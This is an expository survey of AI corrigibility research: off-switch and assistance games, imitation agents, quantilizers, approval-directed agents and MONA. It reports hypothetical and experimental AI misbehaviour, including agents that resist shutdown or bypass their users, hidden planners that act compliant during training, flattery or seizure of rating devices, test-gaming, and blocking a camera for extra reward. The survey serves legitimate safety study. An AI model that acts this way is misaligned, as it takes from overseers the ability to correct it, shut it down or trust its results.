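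Designers cannot simply make the robot very unsure of everything, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants keeps proposing or choosing the wrong things. The loss grows with the number of options. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, adds that a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. They conclude that in the long run a robot should decide intelligently when to obey.

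### Misleading answers and programming errors

That conclusion is reassuring only if the robot's beliefs are reasonable. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a very small error rate is enough to stop an AI assistant deferring. The assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice and thinks that its value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, while asking a perfectly reliable Alice and following her answer is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, perhaps because she mishears the question, lies or deceives herself, deferring to her is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, the assistant loses nothing by listening to Alice first, but it would book even if she refused, because the expected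 value of booking would still be above zero. An assistant may therefore want to learn what people think without being willing to do what they say.

Neth also doubts that every AI agent would want to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never loses, on average, by taking free information, provided it is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will manage it. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case may also avoid evidence that could mislead it. These arguments remove the guarantee of deference, though they do not show how often deference would fail in practice. Neth answers that misleading signals are common and that one failure could be irreversible, for instance if an AI carried out a climate plan that permanently turned the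 sky orange.

High stakes can also favour deference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a shutdown request is itself evidence that continuing may be catastrophic, and that an agent that cares about people's preferences should respond to it. In the example above, if the bad outcome is −100 instead of −20, the robot that is 95 per cent sure gets 4.5 from acting and 6.6 from deferring to the same error-prone human, so it defers, as long as it recognises that −100 is bad.

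*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the robot may have the wrong reward function. A safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action either gains 2 or loses 50. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. This robot is properly uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human says about θ changes its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs 5 per cent of the time, which is enough to make the human's expected payoff negative. A mistaken prior can have the same effect.

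Milli and colleagues had suggested a check for such mistakes. The robot obeys every order at first and tests whether its model predicts them, and it keeps obeying if the model predicts badly. They also found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something people care about, while extra features make it obey more, so designers who want to be safe should include too many features rather than too few. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then always performs the bad action, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

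Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and overrides everything else. In the game with the sign error, such a switch, if hard-wired, gives the human a net gain of 0.9. The gain disappears if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works, so the robot must also have no incentive to avoid or remove it. Carey thought such a design was feasible within CIRL.

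### Fully updated deference

MIRI's objection is more fundamental, because it applies even when an agent's code works as its programmers intended. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes hypothetical programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. They expect to correct any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it resists being switched off because it could then no longer drug people. It is uncertain about the details of its goal, but the programmers' mistake is in the rule that determines what counts as evidence about that goal.

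Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed this into the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent defers because people know something about its goal that it does not, but it can also learn this by watching them, questioning them and reading what they write. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from their objections. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could settle, the agent averages over it and acts as if it had a fixed utility function. It may also foresee this and avoid being switched off now so that it can act on its conclusions later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

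The off-switch game shows how this could happen. If the robot is 60 per cent confident that the action is good, deferring to the human who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth 3.2. If it could instead disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action is good, and then decide, that would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

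If designers made the agent believe that human behaviour reveals little about its goal, so that it never finished learning, the agent would also have little reason to let people's behaviour guide it.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Under these conditions, the agent has learned the hidden variable behind the person's preferences, knows everything the person has observed and controls its own shutdown, and the person never asks needlessly. The agent then shuts down because it has reached the same conclusion as the person.

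So the objection matters when the agent would reach a wrong final conclusion, because of an error in its prior or in its rule for learning from evidence. Yudkowsky grants that such a rule might be far simpler to write than human values themselves, but in 2017 he knew of no satisfactory one. As in IRL, the rule has to contain assumptions about people, and some of these may be wrong. This seems to me the weakest point of the off-switch argument, because uncertainty protects people only from those designers' mistakes about values that the agent can recognise as possible.

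### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files on someone's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

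| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has, so they refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This policy earns 1 on average. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and agrees only on version 2.0, which raises the average to 7/4. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the person in the best solution, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

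If the assistant can say which code it has, the person can decide every case correctly, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. When these conditions are only partly met, giving the person more information or letting the assistant send a short message can make the assistant defer less often in some games, even though the expected payoff never falls.

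In this model, the person benefits when the assistant bypasses them, because the assistant's goal and beliefs are correct by assumption. In practice, someone whose assistant has just run code without permission cannot easily tell whether it had better information or the wrong goal.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny settings, typically with ten or so possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees the plan for the house. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly.

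Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO could build a house from a known plan but failed when the plan was hidden. The shared reward depended partly on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the next block was often wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that touching blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Even when it was rewarded only for its own blocks and given some extra training on which blocks to place, it built just 7 per cent of the house. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it may then gain from getting in the human's way.

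AssistanceZero, the algorithm Laidlaw and colleagues developed, separates predicting the human's goal from acting on that prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which simulates possible continuations before each move and so needs to know the state and reward that each move leads to. In an assistance game, this information is missing because the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on the human's hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore added two outputs, called prediction heads, to AlphaZero's neural network. One predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and the other predicts the human's next action. The search uses these predictions to estimate rewards and future states.

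A simulated human took 158 building actions with this assistant, compared with 200 when working alone. Together they completed 80 per cent of the house, compared with 71 per cent for the human alone, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The assistant did equally well when it chose its moves without searching, so the improvement came from training rather than extra computation during play.

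The simulated human has to resemble real people. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied people who are still finding out what they like, and showed that an assistant that ignores this can be worse than no assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour, using recordings of five people. Models that maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly, while models that imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, and the team used it to train the assistant for a study with real players.

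Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero removed the other excess blocks.

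This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant at a much larger scale than before. It is weaker evidence that the method beats RLHF, because the comparison included only RLHF's first stage, imitation training. The safety argument also remains largely untested, because the game had no off switch and the designers knew exactly how the reward depended on the plan, so the assistant could not have the kind of error that worried Carey and MIRI.

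### Guarantees and language models

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with proven performance guarantees when the game repeats many times. In each round the human, whose preference may have changed, acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. With ten possible preferences and ten actions per player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try. The algorithms still approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different turn out to be the same.

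The human has to follow an algorithm too, and it must change policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if preferences can shift in response to earlier events in the game. This is a serious restriction for assistants that people talk to every day, since conversation can change what people want.

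Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model with an assistance game. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation. It would also gain less by misleading the user, because the judge would know the real task. In a programming version, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so the assistant would benefit from fixing bugs the user had not noticed. The assistant could still raise its score by fooling the judge. It would also learn to help real people only to the extent that the simulated user behaved like them.

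## Imitation agents: doing what a person would do

An imitation agent predicts what a person would do in its place and does the same, without trying to work out what people want. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it imitate what a trusted human would do if given some time to think. An agent that succeeded would do no worse than that person would with the machine's capabilities.

Nobody is ever actually in a robot's place, so Christiano, in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, imagines a person operating the machine by remote control. The machine predicts the person's commands from its own sensor readings. A perfect copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plot to take over the world unless the person at the controls would. It would also copy that person's mistakes and vices, so the choice of person matters a great deal. Taylor and colleagues point out that the wording of the target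 matters too, because a machine trying to find out what someone would have done might operate on their brain.

### How small errors grow

The simplest way to build an imitation agent is *behavioural cloning*. The designers record what an expert did in various situations, then train a network to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary supervised learning. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, notes that much of machine learning was already imitation in this sense, since translation systems copy translators and object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures.

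Driving is harder to copy than labelling, because a wrong turn of the wheel changes what the driver sees next. Suppose a cloned driver makes one mistake in 1,000 steps while it is on the expert's route. After a mistake it is somewhere the expert never went, has no examples to go by, and gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps it makes about 5 mistakes on average, where a labeller with the same error rate would make 0.1. Over 200 steps it makes about 19, so doubling the journey nearly quadruples the mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. If J is the total cost over T steps, no step costs more than 1, and ε is the clone's error rate in the expert's situations, then

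J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, a method that reduces this growth. The clone drives, and the expert is asked what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The answers are added to the data and the clone is retrained. Repeating this teaches the clone how to get back to the road. Its total penalty for mistakes then exceeds the expert's by roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the clone itself meets. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small on an open road, where the expert soon recovers, but beside a cliff it can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than before. DAgger therefore helps least with irreversible mistakes,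 which matter most for control.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a clone can avoid it if it uses one rule throughout the task and is trained to maximize the log probability it gives to the expert's actions. If the expert also always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, clones fell no further behind the expert when the task was longer. The proof assumes that the clone can represent the expert's rule, and the quadratic growth can return if the expert's choices are partly random, as people's usually are.

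### Scoring an imitation

Taylor and colleagues ask whether there is a measurable score that a system can raise only by imitating a person better. They imagine a system A that has seen many questions and one person's answers, and must answer new questions as that person would. In the adversarial version, a second system B guesses whether each answer came from A or from the person, and A scores by fooling B. This fails if B is a weak judge. For example, if B understands grammar but not content, A learns only to write grammatical answers. Even a strong judge can miss things. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of photographs of cat drawings that contain hidden messages B cannot detect.

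The alternative is the logarithmic score. A assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. On average A does best by reporting the true probabilities, and it gains nothing by hiding messages. However, the score does not show whether the imitation is good in absolute terms, because a low score might mean that A imitates badly or only that the person is hard to predict. By contrast, if the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and A cannot, B can catch A by checking its solution.

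Both scores can mislead when the machine cannot do what the person does. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person does. If the robot always fails, it matches the person 5 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds slowly, it never matches, and any judge can tell it from the person. The robot that always fails therefore gets the better scores, although its trainer would much prefer slow success.

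Christiano's partial remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to work in a way the machine can copy. The person must complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for the machine. The machine tries to pass for the person, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart. With luck, both end up stacking slowly. This cannot work if they share no method, for instance if one can only walk and the other can only crawl.

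### Between copying and maximising

Taylor's quantilizer can use imitation as its starting point. Let D(a) be the probability that a person would take action a. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked actions whose total probability under D is q, and samples from them in proportion to D. At q = 1 it imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions a person might take.

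The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, so their probabilities must be divided by q to add up to 1. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

and expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose a person trying to make money on the stock market would choose a plan that crashes it one time in a million. With q = 1 per cent, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in 10,000, and that often only if every such plan is in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser would choose one every time if it paid best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more.

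The limit applies to a single choice, and Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person would take each one time in 100. A person would then cause the disaster one time in a million, but a 1 per cent quantilizer would cause it every time if each action ranked first at its step. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps restores the limit.

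Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, studied what happens when the stated reward leaves something out. Suppose half of people's usual plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. For an agent that imitates these people, the hidden effects average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 50 per cent might keep only the harmful half. Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

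Carey also compared the methods in three games with flawed rewards. In one, the designer wanted a simulated hopper to travel, but the reward was for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopper, at q = 1 per cent, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers had to learn from samples of human play, which may explain some of the gap. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical for a different reason, predicting that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

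### Language models as imitators

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from. Language models are an obvious candidate. In *pretraining*, developers use the logarithmic score to train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. This is behavioural cloning on a far larger scale than anyone had tried in 2016, when Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would extend to work as complex as designing a jet engine. The machine might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

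Pretraining teaches networks a good deal about human psychology. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict what people did in hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models, which have had only pretraining, got better at this with each generation.

These models imitate whoever wrote the text, but the original proposal was to imitate someone trustworthy. Binz and colleagues tried telling the models about each participant, including age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, but this made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's choices. A longer record of one person might work better, but a short description is evidently not enough to make a model of people in general imitate a particular person.

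Developers then train base models further to make them useful assistants, and in almost every comparison this made them worse at predicting people. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human shortcuts and biases. But Centaur, a model that researchers trained further on data from psychology experiments, became better at predicting people, even in new tasks.

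An assistant that avoids a common fallacy is less human-like and more useful, so some of this drift is welcome. It does weaken the argument that the assistant is safe because it does what a person would do. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows what the ideal result of such training would be:

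π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x))

Here π₀(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and r(x) is the reward, scaled by the strength of the penalty. This resembles a quantilizer, since good answers become more likely in proportion to how likely they already were, but it has no fixed limit on how much an answer's probability can grow. If one answer has an original probability of one in a million and a reward of 14, and all the others have a reward of 0, that answer ends up with more than half the probability.

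*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem. The penalty keeps the agent close to a prediction of what people would do, which can differ from what they would actually do. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some simple, unprecedented event, and will then do whatever maximises the reward. This hypothesis fits all past behaviour perfectly and takes only a little more code to state than the truth, so an ideal predictor must assign it a non-negligible probability. The agent can therefore act like a person until the event happens and then maximise its reward, while incurring only a limited total penalty. More data hardly helps, because there is always some simple event that has not happened yet.

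When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with such a penalty, it did exploit the original model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do. Their version requires too much computation to run, so they could not test it.

### Is the person a ceiling?

An agent trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its data. They made it choose likely moves more often than the players did, a setting known as low temperature. If 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among three mistakes, a model that always plays the most common move will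 get that position right every time. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this denoising. They describe two other ways to surpass the people in the data: relying on whichever expert suits the question, and combining knowledge from several experts.

Denoising fails when players make a particular mistake more often than they find the best move. *when to use quantilization* argues that imitating people can basically only produce a machine that thinks faster than they do, not better. Christiano's answer was to imitate a person who already has AI help, an idea that later became amplification.

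### Predicting people by unhuman means

A machine could predict people well without thinking as they do. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might replace "achieve this as a person would" with the simpler rule "achieve this optimally". Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might make plans of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network could contain a planner with its own goals, which would imitate people during training so that training would not modify it, then pursue those goals later.

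Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to all three. They note that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very bad imitator. A machine clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning, because its data contain many examples of human planning. A planner inside the network might work out which emails would get a factory built, but the emails would not be sent, because the network uses the plan only to predict what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner waiting for a later chance to act would contribute nothing to the predictions during training, so training would gradually remove it or use its part of the network for something more useful.

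That last reply is a theoretical claim about how training works, and they offer no experiment to support it. They also claim only that imitators would probably not cause human extinction, so imitators might still cause lesser harms. Even if they are right, their argument applies only to base models, not to the assistants that developers make from them by reinforcement learning. Both researchers also worked on the 2024 paper about the penalty, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning can adopt behaviour to which the imitator assigned a very low probability.

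## Approval-directed agents: taking the action an overseer would rate highest

People can often recognise a good action that they would not have thought of or could not have carried out. An imitation agent makes no use of this ability. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* (2014) proposes a machine that does. For every action it could take, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give after thinking about the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

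chosen action = the a for which E[rating(a)] is largest

An approval-directed agent would be easy to program if a machine could answer questions in English. For each possible action, the machine would work out what rating from 0 to 1 the overseer would give it if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

The overseer seldom has to actually rate an action, so one person can oversee many agents. The imagined overseer can also have things the real one lacks, such as a team of assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. The overseer can also judge very small steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, and the program could then play much better than the overseer does. For any single choice, however, the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality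 of the decision.

### Predicted ratings and received ratings

If a reinforcement learner received these ratings as its reward, training would push it towards a large total over time. It could raise every later rating by flattering or drugging the overseer, or by seizing the device that records the ratings. An approval-directed agent instead considers only the rating of the action it is about to take, so later ratings do not affect its choice.

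An action might still raise its own rating. Christiano answered this with an example in which action X makes the overseer add 0.2 to all their ratings, but they always rate action Y 0.1 higher than X. If X would normally get 0.5, the ratings are:

| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If the agent takes Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that wanted to receive a high rating would take X, because it would receive 0.7 for taking X and 0.6 for taking Y. Christiano's agent compares the two ratings within each row, under the same expectation about what will happen. Y is rated higher in both rows, so the agent takes Y, although it receives a lower rating as a result.

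An approval-directed agent would seize the rating device if it expected to then give the seizure the highest rating. Seizing the device would have the highest predicted rating, and by acting on that prediction the agent would make it true. Christiano accepted that such a belief could be self-fulfilling, but argued that the agent has no built-in incentive to take over.

Christiano later described a version that programmers could have written at the time. The agent usually acts without review, but a small random sample of its proposed actions goes to a human operator, who scores each one from −1 to 1. The agent learns to choose actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them.

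### How to rate a risky action

The agent often cannot tell exactly how the overseer would rate an action, so the size of the ratings matters. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. Suppose the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. A detour is the best action only if the bridge is going to collapse, so its expected rating is 0.01. Crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses.

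One remedy is to make the ratings reflect what is at stake. If a safe crossing gets 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, the expected ratings are

crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

detour: 0.9

and the agent takes the detour. With these ratings, it would cross only if it thought the chance of collapse was below about 1 in 1,000. Another remedy is to judge the agent by what it knew, and give crossing a high rating only if the agent knew that the bridge was safe. Christiano recommends using both. Both are easier if the overseer understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

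Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes give the highest rating to consulting the real overseer, even if the agent already knows the answer. The agent will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

### The claimed advantages

Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in an agent's goal. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will work half-heartedly, and people will soon notice. The agent will not pursue a distorted version of the overseer's values or try to hide the problem, unless the overseer approves of hiding it.

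Christiano saw one way this could go badly wrong. The designers might accidentally specify the wrong overseer, and that overseer might be intelligent and have their own aims. The overseer would then approve of whatever looks reasonable to the designers, because otherwise the designers would find the bug and end the overseer's influence. Christiano thought this unlikely, since a failed description of one person will probably not describe another person of similar intelligence.

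The design also locks in very few of its makers' early choices. An agent with a fixed goal may never correct a mistake in that goal, in its initial probabilities or in its rule for making decisions. An approval-directed agent will look for flaws in itself if the overseer wants it to, and can change its way of reasoning or even its overseer. If it is told to switch off, it will do so as long as the overseer would rate that higher, even if it believes it could do more good by staying on.

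A rational agent with a goal generally wants to keep that goal. But an approval-directed agent remains approval-directed only if its overseer approves of that, so it is as stable as the overseer is. Christiano regards this as an advantage, because an overseer can become wiser while keeping the same values. But as one reader of the essay pointed out, a manipulator would only have to persuade the overseer once, to hand over the role of overseer.

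Another advantage is that rating an action takes less reflection than ranking whole futures. If an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given what the agent knows. That might take a few hours of thought at a desk, which is much closer to ordinary life than the reflection needed to evaluate a future that lasts billions of years. People might become quite different in the course of that much reflection. They might lose interest in the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation.

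### How good the predictions must be

In Christiano's view, the right interpretation of human preferences is surrounded by a huge range of "good enough" ones. Designers only have to reach one of these, because people can then correct the agent's remaining errors.

Yudkowsky feared that a machine that modelled people as utility maximisers would expect them to approve a fatal plan. Christiano thought the machine's mistake would be easy to detect, because people have discussed this kind of disaster in advance. If someone says that a plan would be a catastrophic mistake, the machine only has to infer that they would not approve of it. That requires some understanding of how people's words relate to their actions, but much less than modelling a person as a rational maximiser does.

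Christiano also doubted that a machine would model people this way, because expected utility theory describes people poorly even in ordinary cases. Taken literally, it can hardly reproduce a single human decision. The machine doesn't have to get a strange case right at the first attempt, as long as it detects that several of its hypotheses disagree and treats the case as uncertain.

Language models have made Christiano's side of this exchange more convincing, since they have learned a lot about what people say they want and fear. Ryan Carey's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns how the agent uses its predictions. Suppose the agent's model greatly overrates one action in a million. An agent that chooses among 100 ordinary actions will encounter one of these about once in 10,000 choices. An agent that searches through a billion actions will find about 1,000 of them, and their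 inflated ratings may well be the highest.

Even a perfect model of the overseer would not solve this problem, because the overseer makes mistakes. If an agent showed a simulated overseer enough descriptions of long plans, it would eventually find one that misled the overseer into approving it. The usual answer is to make the overseer smarter than the process that proposes the actions, which probably requires help from other AI systems.

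### Christiano's three worries

Christiano was not sure that an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one unless its overseer was extremely powerful. It was also unclear whether designers could define approval by giving examples, or whether the machine would first have to share their concepts. Data about cause and effect are much more plentiful than data about what people approve of. Christiano was cautiously optimistic on both questions, and had already come across a case where approval was easy to use, in which a program had to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could have labelled some cases with the better method and trained a model to predict the labels. The model could also have indicated when it needed more labels.

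Christiano's main concern was that the agent might pursue goals internally. To predict a rating, it has to decide which calculations to make, and it might choose them to serve the goal of predicting well. Christiano suggested applying the approval rule inside the agent too, so that it makes each calculation because the overseer would approve of it. An overseer would not approve of a search for errors in their own ratings, so such an agent would not try to exploit those errors.

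The rule cannot govern every step the computer takes, because checking whether the overseer approves requires moving data around, and at that level the computer follows its program. One reader also objected that errors in the overseer's ratings would reappear one level lower. The rule is also hard to apply to a neural network, because training adjusts the network's behaviour without giving designers much control over how it reasons. In 2014 Christiano thought that a search over such black boxes probably could not produce approval-directed agents, but he later changed his mind and made this case a priority.

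### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that comes close to Christiano's proposal. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where "myopic" means short-sighted. Ordinary RL trains an agent in state sᵢ to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

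MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's approval of the current action:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here A(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but training rewards each step only if it has an immediate benefit or the overseer can see why it is useful.

MONA is aimed at *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through several actions that would not have earned it separately. The overseer may not recognise what the agent is doing, but MONA does not require them to, because the agent gets no credit for later rewards that an action makes possible.

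Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could influence directly to get a higher score. Under ordinary RL, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, an agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. It therefore has no reason to prepare a trick for later, even if it knows how, but it still has a reason to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

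The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained network may have other aims. Farquhar and colleagues mention that Richard Ngo raised this concern about short-sighted training in 2020, warning that a network could learn to optimise on its own. Christiano's worry about goals inside the agent is similar.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of the tests it passed. Farquhar and colleagues told the first model that it was a "bad programmer", because otherwise it would have been too good at the problems to improve much.

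Suppose the problem is to recognise prime numbers. Ten tests that all use primes earn 1 point for being valid and correct, and a program that always answers "yes" earns a second point by passing them all. Thorough tests also earn the first point, but they make the second harder to get. Ordinary RL gives the choice of tests credit for both points, so it favours easy tests, while MONA gives it credit only for the first.

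In ten training runs with each method, models trained with ordinary RL earned a higher measured reward than those trained with MONA but wrote worse programs, which did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same scores, and the model tried the trick during training under both, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

Another experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The game is supposed to end after one box, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. The agent can therefore block the camera and push in both boxes. With a limit of 50 steps, this earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, while playing as intended earns less than 1.

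In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed data that the MONA team had released from neural networks trained on this game, and trained new agents using approval from a learned model.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

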